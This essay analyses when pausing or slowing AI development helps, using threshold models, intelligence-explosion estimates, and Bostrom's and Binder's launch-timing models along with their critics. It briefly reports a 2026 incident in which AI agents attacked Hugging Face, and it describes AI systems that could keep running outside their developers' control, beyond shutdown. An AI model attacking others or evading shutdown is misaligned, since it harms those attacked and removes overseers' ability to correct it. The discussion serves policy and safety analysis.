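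The political effect of an early pause can determine whether it helps or does harm. Suppose governments could pause AI for three months now, and there is a 30 percent chance that they will pause it for 12 months later, when the danger is greater. If the early pause is used to train auditors and this raises the chance of the later one to 40 percent, it adds 1.2 expected months to its own three. If it discredits the idea of pausing and the chance falls to 10 percent, it loses 2.4 expected months, and the net gain is only 0.6. If later months are worth twice as much as early ones, the discredited pause does net harm, because the 2.4 months lost are worth 4.8 early months and the pause gained only three.

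### What followed the 2023 letter

No leading company stopped training stronger models after the open letter of March 2023. By the end of the year, companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, President Biden had ordered developers to report on their most powerful models, and Britain had held the first international summit on AI safety. The letter may have helped, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already drawn the public's attention to AI, and nobody can separate their influence from the letter's. Some of the gains didn't last, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

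American policy turned towards racing. In 2024 a US commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 stated that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). This shift fits Bostrom's worry about signalling strategic importance, but is weak evidence for it, because rivalry with China and the commercial success of AI could have produced the same policies without any letter.

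The other fear was that an ignored warning would discredit the people who gave it. Three years after the 2023 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies backed the call for tools to pace AI, according to IFP, and Amodei soon argued for slower progress too. If the letter did damage its signatories' credibility, the damage was small or short-lived. We can't learn from this episode what happens when a pause comes too early, because no pause took place.

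### The incidents of 2026

Accidents should produce a balancing loop. Faster development leads to more incidents, which make people want to slow down. If the slowdown then prevents incidents, support for it weakens.

The first large test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the autumn, safety staff resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI and publicly criticized the companies. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the attack.

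The White House changed course, though the shift had begun before July. An executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported on June 2. A second order followed in late September, together with the voluntary accord on safety controls and audits. Vice President Vance presented them as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

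Congress moved more slowly. On July 23, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). By mid-September, senators had also proposed a ban on superintelligence and a separate safety bill, but Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of them (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). In late November, Ted Lieu, the July bill's main sponsor and the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, still wanted it passed before the new Congress began (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

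American public opinion favours a slower pace. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, with concern in both parties. In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) had reported a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. The difference between the polls isn't evidence that concern rose, because they may have asked different people different questions, and neither shows what Americans thought before July. The concern in both parties counts against Bostrom's fear of polarisation, at least so far. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) counts against the fear of a permanent ban, since its poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

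The July attack plausibly strengthened the demand for outside auditors and shutdown powers, given the timing, but how much of the change it caused is much less clear. The employees' letter, the resignations, the executives' own calls for a slowdown and the midterm elections all fell within a few months of the attack, and a lawsuit from November can hardly have changed the law by early December. None of the measures adopted so far limits the speed of development. Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, so fear of a rival is weakening the reaction to incidents.

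The reaction may also come too late. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the president will face these decisions in a sudden crisis and will have to use whatever plans and tools already exist. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to train auditors and develop ways to check compliance with an agreement before anyone is ready to sign one.

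*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by December 4. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, is the first to address pace directly. It would let a federal AI standards centre limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or how many resources the company puts into development. The government could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other powers would take effect only after 18 months. The takeoff in Gan's scenario also lasts 18 months, so even if Congress passed the act on the day takeoff began, the limits on pace might not take effect until it was over.

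## Thresholds that break per-year estimates

A legal limit on the pace of AI development gives no protection during the takeoff period if it takes effect a month after that period ends. Other preparations may also be all-or-nothing, such as inspectors' ability to verify an agreement between two countries or a company's ability to shut down a model that resists. If safety depends on one of these abilities, work on it lowers the risk only once the work is finished.

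### A requirement that people meet or miss

The value of a year of delay is then

chance of meeting the requirement during that year × fall in risk from meeting it.

Say the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if nobody meets the requirement before dangerous AI arrives and 5 percent if somebody does, so that meeting it saves 75 points. With some invented chances for each year, the years have these values:

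| Year of delay | Chance of meeting the requirement that year | Points saved | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.75 | 76.25% |
| 2 | 35% | 26.25 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 18.75 | 31.25% |
| 4 | 10% | 7.5 | 23.75% |

The four years together reduce the risk by 56 points. Multiplying the first year's reduction by four would give 15 points, and multiplying the second year's by four would give 105, which is more than the whole risk.

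Nobody would ever see a year save 26 points. If the requirement takes 20 months of work, a delay of 19 months saves nothing and a delay of 20 months saves all 75 points. The forecaster doesn't know whether it takes 8 months, 20 or 50, and so averages over the possibilities. If F(t) is the chance that t years are enough, the expected risk in percent is

80 - 75 × F(t),

which is a smooth curve whenever F is smooth. On this curve a month in the second year is worth about 2.2 points, because it brings a 3 percent chance of saving 75 points and a 97 percent chance of saving nothing.

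A per-month estimate is therefore reasonable for someone who can't tell where the step lies, but it goes out of date as soon as they learn more. At the start, the fourth year is worth 7.5 points. If researchers still haven't met the requirement after three years, the chance that they meet it in the fourth rises to 10/35, or 29 percent, which makes that year worth 21 points. If they have already met it by then, the fourth year is worth nothing.

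Safety may also depend on several requirements, such as a reliable way to align models and a working system of inspection. With two independent requirements, each with the chances in the table, the four years lower the risk by 0.2, 11.8, 19.7 and 10.5 points. The first year becomes almost worthless and the third the most valuable. Meeting one requirement doesn't lower the risk until the other is also met, so a funder who judged each by its own effect on risk would wrongly give up on both.

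### A ceiling on hazard and a deadline for delay

Governments can also create a threshold by making promises. Gan asks when a government can promise both that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up. The ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent for each.

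The final model of the takeoff period would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month if researchers had learned nothing about safety. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Even a laboratory that gave safety research all its computing power would learn only 2.74 times as fast as usual, because of diminishing returns. At the fitted safety yield, each halving would then take 2.9 months, and all of them together at least

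ln(57.3)/(0.0861 × 2.74) = 17.2 months.

The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows another 12. The necessary learning fits into those 30 months only if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.57 (17.2/30) times Gan's fitted value. Below 0.57, no rule for pauses and slowdowns can satisfy both promises.

A working rule requires somewhat higher productivity because the laboratory also has to build the final model. Advancing at full pace doubles the hazard at the last step, so the hazard must be halved once more, and capability research needs some of the computing power. Gan's strictest design starts with a year of safety research alone, then follows the original development path with all spare computing power still going to safety. This design meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a working rule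 nor shows that none exists.

By the same arithmetic, if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the necessary learning takes at least 34.4 months. The final model must then arrive at least 16.4 months late for the delay to achieve anything by this standard. Extending the deadline from 12 months to 15 would not let the government keep its promise about the hazard.

Enforcing the ceiling anyway can increase the risk. In Gan's simulations, a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling lowers its risk by 10.5 percentage points compared with full speed if research has the fitted productivity. At half that productivity, staying under the ceiling takes 25 extra months and raises the risk by 6.6 points. At a quarter, it takes 52 extra months and raises the risk by 20 points, because a moderate hazard over many more months adds up to more danger. These comparisons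 hold the full-speed risk at 75 percent. If less productive research also makes full speed more dangerous, the ceiling still lowers the risk at half productivity, from 93.5 to 88.1 percent, but it takes almost 33 months of delay.

The real productivity could easily be below 0.57. If safeguards rather than extra research time account for half of the improvement that Gan used to fit the yield, productivity is only about 0.4 of the fitted value. The thresholds also depend on other assumptions. For example, if half of all safety knowledge stops working by the end of the takeoff period, learning first and then repeating the path requires a productivity of 1.07.

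However, Gan's hazard falls smoothly as knowledge grows, with no jump at 0.57 or 0.69. The threshold comes from the government's choice of a limit. Keeping to that limit doesn't guarantee safety, since a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Learning first has a risk of only 8 percent at a productivity of 0.69, because its hazard stays far below the limit for most of the time.

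### Why a short pause can be worse than none

Gan finds that a laboratory that will repeat its original path after a pause does best either not to pause or to pause for as long as allowed. This finding matters most when some of what researchers learn doesn't apply to later models. For example, a laboratory's present model might carry a hazard of 0.12 a month, with a further hazard of 1 still ahead. Each month of research lowers the present model's hazard by 18 percent, but if only half of what researchers learn still applies to later models, it lowers the hazard ahead by just under 10 percent.

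| Length of pause | Hazard added while waiting | Later hazard removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.109 | 0.095 | +0.014 |
| 3 months | 0.271 | 0.259 | +0.012 |
| 6 months | 0.419 | 0.451 | -0.032 |
| 12 months | 0.546 | 0.699 | -0.153 |

In the first month, waiting adds more hazard than it removes. Both amounts shrink in later months, but the added hazard shrinks faster because new knowledge protects the present model better than later ones. After about two months, each further month reduces total hazard, and after four months these reductions have offset the earlier increase. Extrapolating from a one-month pause would suggest that a year's pause adds 0.16 of hazard, when it removes almost that much.

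So a laboratory with a three-month lead should not pause at all, while one with a year's lead should use the whole year.

This advice assumes that the laboratory knows how long its lead is, and it leaves out the ceiling on hazard. With a ceiling, the government has to compare the shortest pause that keeps hazard within that ceiling to the longest pause that the deadline allows.

Some start dates fail whatever the length. With the ceiling of 0.15 discussed earlier, a year's pause could start too early as well as too late. The table adds Gan's results for other ceilings in the same case, where research becomes three times as productive and half the knowledge fades:

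| Ceiling on monthly hazard | Shortest immediate pause that would comply | Months in which a year's pause can start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | 35.5 months | none |
| 0.15 | 23.5 months | 13.5 to 15.8 |
| 0.30 | 16.0 months | 8.5 to 16.7 |
| 0.50 | 10.5 months | 0 to 17.2 |

No start date for a pause meets the strictest ceiling. Tripling the ceiling allows start dates within a period of about ten weeks, and doubling it again extends that period to eight months. An immediate pause eventually breaks the strictest ceiling but still lowers the total risk by 45 points. A government that judged success only by compliance would give up that whole reduction.

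### When AI progress sustains itself

The growth of AI may also have a threshold. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code on a fixed stock of chips, so it wouldn't have to wait for new factories.

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into it. Economists often write the speed of progress as

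dA/dt = A^(1-β) × E^λ,

where λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software has the same effect as more researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ-β). The outcome depends on the ratio λ/β, the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times that software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and growth fades. If r is above 1, each takes less time and growth accelerates.

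Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, their figure for recent software progress, and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months progress is ten times as fast, and what now takes a year takes five weeks. The table extends the calculation to other returns, with β set to 1:

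| Returns to research (r) | Second doubling, in months | Months to software 500 times as good | Months to software a million times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 75 | 454 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 41 | 90 |
| 1.2 | 3.9 | 25 | 33 |
| 1.4 | 3.4 | 17 | 19 |

The second doubling takes 3.5 to 5 months in every row, but a millionfold improvement takes anywhere from 1.5 to 38 years. No real technology would follow these curves to the end, because r must fall below 1 as progress approaches physical limits.

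The same delay can be useless or decisive, depending on r. Suppose safety researchers and governments need 30 months to prepare between the full automation of AI research and the 500-fold improvement, and that the risk is 5 percent if they get that time and 80 percent if they don't. If r is 1 or less, they have enough time without a delay, so delaying by a year doesn't reduce the risk. If r is 1.2, they are five months short, and a year's delay lowers the risk by 75 percentage points. If r is 1.4, a year's delay gives them only 29 months, so the risk stays at 80 percent, but a 13-month delay would lower it to 5 percent. If automated researchers also shorten the preparation, r matters less.

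A rule that slows research by a fixed proportion adds the least time when the improvement would have come soonest anyway. Halving the speed of research adds 75 months to the time a 500-fold improvement takes if r is 0.8, but only 17 if r is 1.4. A late halt, by contrast, holds back more when progress has sped up. Once progress is ten times as fast as at the start, a one-month halt holds back as much progress as a ten-month halt would have at the start. If r is 0.8, progress has slowed to less than a third of its initial pace by the time software is 500 times as good, so a one-month halt then holds back less than a third as much as it would have at the start.

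### Estimates of the returns to research

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought, a research group, compared how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows, and found that software probably improves faster. At Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, then estimated r in three fields of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, made a new estimate and compared it with the earlier ones:

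| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli also lists an older estimate for chess programs, which is only 0.83. Chan and colleagues judge that r is probably above 1, but this adds little independent evidence because they rely on Ho and Whitfill's numbers and two of Chan's co-authors wrote the Forethought paper.

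The data behind estimates of r are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. When Ho and Whitfill instead used the growth of staff and computing power at OpenAI, the implied r for language models was about 0.96. This is half the estimate from papers, which puts it below the threshold instead of above it. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later Forethought paper, objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees.

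Tadepalli argues that a single r leaves out a second requirement for a software explosion. AI has to run more efficiently, so that the same chips can support more automated researchers, and it has to take over a growing share of research tasks. Efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks people still do, while automating more tasks without those gains means a fixed number of automated researchers must cover more work. A software explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and the range of tasks automated.

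The returns on capability come to 3.45, because the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. The returns on efficiency are weaker, at 1.07, which is the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year) divided by that of research staff (0.86 a year), both in logarithmic units. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges reflect only the spread of the published evidence.

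The measurement closest to what the theory requires is the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test, which gives a growth rate of 1.17 and returns of 1.36. But it covers only a few open models over a short period, so Tadepalli's efficiency figure combines it with estimates for training, which show slower growth.

### Whether chips would hold progress back

These estimates mostly assume that thinking is what limits research. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a software explosion by definition adds no chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If extra researchers can only partly make up for a shortage of computing power, the effective returns are one third of the figures above. Even the estimate of 1.89 then falls to 0.63, so growth fades.

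It is uncertain how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this from data on AI companies. In its main model, labour replaces computing power easily, and an explosion remains possible. When the paper accounts for the growing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, the two become strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The answer depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Forethought thinks they may, because better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power that experiments need. Chan and colleagues point out that this doesn't help if the experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

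Progress could still be fast with a bottleneck. With a standard formula from economics and a fairly mild bottleneck, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, according to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* That rules out an endless explosion but would still compress a year of progress into 12 days. The limit depends heavily on the bottleneck's severity, which the formula measures with a negative number, ρ. If computing power and labour carry equal weight, the limit is 2^(-1/ρ), which is 32 at the essay's value of -0.2 but only 4 at -0.5. For safety, the difference between a 4-fold and a 32-fold speed-up may matter more than whether growth could in theory continue forever.

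### The case that real risks are gradual

Many researchers expect no sharp thresholds. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay on the website Interconnects, argues that AI is improving at many tasks at once and that over a few years it will come to do reliably what it now does only rarely. It also argues that systems intelligent enough to transform whole fields are unlikely. On this view, preparation has no fixed deadline, and each additional year of it helps a little.

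There are good theoretical reasons for this view. A danger usually has many parts, and researchers solve them at different times. If ten separate problems contribute equally to the hazard, and solving them all lowers the risk from 80 to 5 percent, the first solution lowers it by 3.4 percentage points and the tenth by 13.7. The reductions grow gradually, so the risk falls faster as more problems are solved but never drops suddenly.

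Even the software threshold has only a gradual effect in the near term. With returns (r) of 0.97, software becomes 500 times as good in 44 months, and with returns of 1.03 it takes 37. Crossing 1 matters enormously over an infinite future, but here it saves only seven months. For preparation, the important factors are how far r is from 1 and how long it stays there. Chan and colleagues add that AI may surpass people in narrow fields long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond.

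The essay's forecast about whole fields is harder to defend, because AI research has changed quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work there that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. A steady improvement in ability can produce such a jump in use when models become reliable enough for people to stop checking every step. But 26 percent is still far from full automation, and Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains are not yet large enough to start an explosion.

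Gradual progress can also run into thresholds elsewhere, such as when a law takes effect, one rival overtakes another, or rivals come to trust each other just enough for both to stop. The strongest candidate for a technical threshold is the point at which AI systems could keep running outside their developers' computers, where nobody could shut them down. Chan and colleagues describe networks of such systems as a possibility for models more capable than today's. Once AI systems can do this, people may no longer be able to correct a mistake, even if it took only a slight improvement in ability to get there.

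A per-year estimate is reasonable when the danger comes from many small problems, or from one large problem whose solution date nobody can predict. It is a poor guide to a delay meant to allow time for a known requirement, such as finishing an inspection system, because what matters then is how many more months the work needs.

### Signs that a threshold is near

A shortening doubling time for software quality would be the most direct sign of self-sustaining growth. If r is 1.4, the first three doublings after full automation take 10.5 months, and if it is 0.8, they take 15.6. That difference would be easy to see with good measurements, but plausible estimates of how fast AI's efficiency improves currently range from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. Tadepalli calculates that learning this rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion can happen, while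 learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

Faster progress alone doesn't prove that the feedback is working, because companies keep adding chips and staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes just under half of the recent growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Observers therefore need to know how much of each advance would have happened if the number of chips had stayed the same.

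Companies could supply much of this evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how many useful ideas they find, which would directly test whether computing power is a bottleneck. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies can afford the large runs.

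Readiness needs different tests. Researchers can check whether a safety method developed on one model still works on the next, which is relevant to both of Gan's promises. Governments can find out how close they are to meeting a requirement by trying to meet it early. For instance, they could have inspectors search for a hidden experiment, or order a data centre to stop one kind of work. Unlike a count of safety papers, a failed drill shows which months of preparation still have to be done.

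All this has to begin before growth accelerates. In Chan and colleagues' example, a doubling takes about two weeks by the time progress is ten times as fast, so a government relying on quarterly reports would learn of several doublings at once.

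## The cost of delay and when to stop waiting

Even if a year of delay is useful for preparation, people spend that year without the benefits of safe advanced AI. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If safe AI would prevent most of these deaths soon after it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to tens of millions more deaths, and a two-year delay to about twice as many. Each person either lives long enough to get a cure or doesn't, but across billions of people the number of deaths grows smoothly with the length of the delay.

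Background dangers that are state hazards, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war, also grow with time. The danger from a new technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing in Beckstead's example, depends instead on whether AI arrives before or after it.

Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Barnett (2026) rests the case for acceleration in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* largely on what AI could do for the billions of people alive today, through faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. If such benefits are permanent and steady, each year of delay loses one year of them. Someone who discounts the future by 3 percent a year would count a one-year delay as losing 3 percent of the benefits' present value and a ten-year delay as losing 26 percent, a little less than ten times as much.

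Over a few years, then, most of these costs grow roughly linearly, so a per-year estimate suits them fairly well. But if research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, the reduction shrinks every year, and eventually another year of delay does more harm than good.

### Binder's rule

In 2021 Binder published a minimal model for finding that date, which Bostrom lists among earlier work. In the model, launching a superintelligent system today would cause a catastrophe with probability p, and research lowers p at a rate r. The world also faces a background hazard h, which a safe superintelligence would remove. Binder counts only whether humanity survives to reach its potential.

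One more year of waiting lowers the launch risk by r × p. It also adds a chance h that some other catastrophe happens first. That catastrophe makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well, so its cost is h × (1 - p). Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens when

p = h/(h + r).

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent, this is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. The table shows what one more year is worth at different levels of risk, for humanity as a whole and for an actor that faces a hazard of 1 percent a year of its own, such as a government that fears destruction in a war:

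| Launch risk now | Fall from one more year, in points | Net gain for humanity | Net gain for the threatened actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | +4.95 | +4.5 |
| 10% | 1.0 | +0.91 | +0.1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | +0.41 | -0.45 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0 | -0.89 |

The threatened actor should launch when the risk has fallen to about 9 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it reaches that level after 17 years, whereas humanity would do best to wait 39. The actor should launch sooner because it has more to fear from waiting, not because either is mistaken about how dangerous the system is or how fast research works.

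Binder concluded from this gap that someone who publishes a safety method might lower the risk to a level that a threatened actor accepts but humanity shouldn't, and so cause a launch that is too early. In the bare model this doesn't raise the total risk much, because the actor would have launched at 9 percent a few years later anyway. It becomes a serious problem if something would have changed in those years, for example if governments were about to agree on a common standard.

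The rule also implies that if the background hazard never falls below some positive level, humanity should eventually launch no matter how dangerous the system is. Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case against permanent stagnation, this matters only over very long periods. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving without AI would take about 4,600 years to fall to 1 percent, the chance of surviving a launch with a fixed risk of 99 percent. Binder's model assigns no value to those 4,600 years themselves, although most people would.

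### Counting the people now alive

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks instead when a launch would be best for people who already exist. Philosophers call this focus a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might be born later, and Bostrom leaves that analysis for another time.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have on average about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

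(1 - x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below 97.1 percent. The result leans heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33.3 percent, or 66.7 percent if life afterwards were also twice as good.

The choice is rarely now or never, so Bostrom next lets the launch risk fall while people wait. He sets the yearly chance of death at 1 in 40 before the launch (m₀) and 1 in 1,400 after a successful one (m₁). Working out the best launch date gives a risk at launch of

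p = (m₀ - m₁)/(m₀ + r).

This is Binder's rule with the ordinary death rate in place of the extinction hazard, plus a small correction for the deaths that continue afterwards. Because the death rate is far higher than the extinction hazard, the acceptable risk is also much higher. If the risk falls 10 percent a year, the acceptable level is 18.6 percent instead of 1 percent.

The next table applies the rule to a launch risk that starts at 50 percent. The waits match Bostrom's own results.

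| Fall in risk per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 0.5% |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If research removes less than about 2.3 percent of the risk a year, more people die during the wait than the added safety would save. If it removes 90 percent a year, almost no risk is left after two years, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest wait, about 9.6 years, comes when research removes roughly 8 percent a year. So news that safety research is going faster than expected may be a reason to wait longer or to launch sooner, depending on the rate people had expected.

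At 10 percent a year, the value of another year of waiting changes so much that a single figure would be badly misleading. The first year adds about 52 years to life expectancy, the fifth adds 20, the tenth makes almost no difference, and the twentieth takes away about 14.

Discounting the future can make the best launch date later or earlier. It gives less weight to the centuries of extra life that a launch might bring, but little less to the risk of dying next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the break-even risk for launching now or never falls from 97 to 44 percent, and the best wait in the 10 percent case rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. But if life after the launch is better as well as longer, an impatient person also has a reason to want it sooner. When it is twice as good, the same discount rate shortens the best wait from 9.2 years to 6.7. By the same equations, discounting starts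 to shorten the wait once life after the launch is about 23 percent better than life before it. Other features of people's preferences have smaller effects. If extra years lose value as a life gets longer, at a rate typical of studies in health economics, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4.

Different groups also have conflicting interests, which averages don't show. If only their own survival counted, a person with a 10 percent chance of dying each year would do best to accept a launch risk of about 48 percent. Bostrom points out that old, sick, poor and unhappy people should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable and secure people, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would make the launch earlier.

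The annual death rate of 1 in 40 is too high for short delays. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and the same chance of dying every year, but for most people now alive the chance is low and rises with age. At the real rate of about 0.75 percent, the same rule would mean waiting until the risk fell to 6 percent. For a wait of a decade or two, the right figure is between 6 and 18.6 percent, because today's population will be older by then. Bostrom's simpler models therefore overstate the deaths in the first years of delay by a factor of more than three.

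### Objections to Bostrom's count

Most of the criticism concerned what Bostrom chose to count. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, was alarmed that a founder of the field of existential risk had written a paper that mostly favours an early launch, even at a risk of 95 percent if research makes no progress and waiting therefore can't help. Haggstrom objected that the paper considers only people alive today, and mainly their well-being rather than what they want, so it leaves out any concern they have for future generations. Haggstrom expected that an ordinary person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

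Jan Kulveit argued similarly on the forum LessWrong that people want their children to have happy lives, and that many want the world not to end whether or not they live to see it. Kulveit thought Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery left out the patient's wishes and handed the decision to a planner. Bostrom answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more complex position and worth working out separately. He agreed that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but said that concern for one's elderly parents favours an earlier one. And an adviser can work out the odds of an operation while leaving the decision to the patient.

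Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, objected more harshly, arguing that the choice of view settles the answer before any modelling starts. If only the people now alive matter, and only AI can give them very long lives, of course they should gamble on AI. If earlier generations had followed the same principle, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they weigh all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on current services than on nuclear waste or the climate. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but said that this is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy.

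Habryka is right that the difference matters, and even a moderate concern for the future changes the result. Suppose people value humanity's survival after them, as a whole, as highly as their own long lives. In Bostrom's equation, this lowers the acceptable launch risk from 18.6 to about 10 percent and lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 15 years. If they value it ten times as highly, the best wait is 30 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 2 percent.

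Another reader tested the 97 percent figure with a thought experiment. In a footnote, Bostrom says the launch risk can mean either the chance that everyone dies or the share of people who die. Under his simplest model, a 97 percent chance of extinction is therefore no worse than a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that plan monstrous, and extinction seems worse because nobody would be left to rebuild. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not.

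The same reader worried that the recommended wait might never end. If the model gives a wait of three years, running it again a year later might give three years again. But in Bostrom's main model the best date depends on the launch risk, which will have fallen during that year, so the second run would give two years. Bostrom warned that delay could still become endless if research stalls or the people in charge keep changing their minds.

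Haggstrom didn't accept that leaving the impersonal analysis for later excuses the paper. In Haggstrom's view, Bostrom can disown the conclusions as just the output of a calculation, while readers in power take them as advice. Haggstrom also wanted a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and noted that the paper doesn't mention consent. This requirement would apply even if Bostrom's numbers were right, because a launch that raises everyone's life expectancy still gambles with the lives of people who might refuse, just as a patient can refuse surgery that a doctor thinks wise.

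Barnett defended the paper, arguing that pausing AI would probably delay medical progress that could save billions of people, and that participants on LessWrong avoid giving that delay serious weight. Barnett thought most people care mainly about those already alive, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. But Barnett admitted that the case for acceleration "depends in large part on the risk being low". That condition matters in Bostrom's model. A low risk favours launching soon, but with a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, a delay of nearly a decade is best on a purely person-affecting view.

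### Counting future people as well

On an impersonal view, deaths during the wait still matter, but the future is so large that they hardly affect the answer. If civilisation could last a billion years at a steady value, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of that value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, the equivalent of ten million years. Bostrom himself concluded in 2003 that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which is more than the number of people who die in a year.

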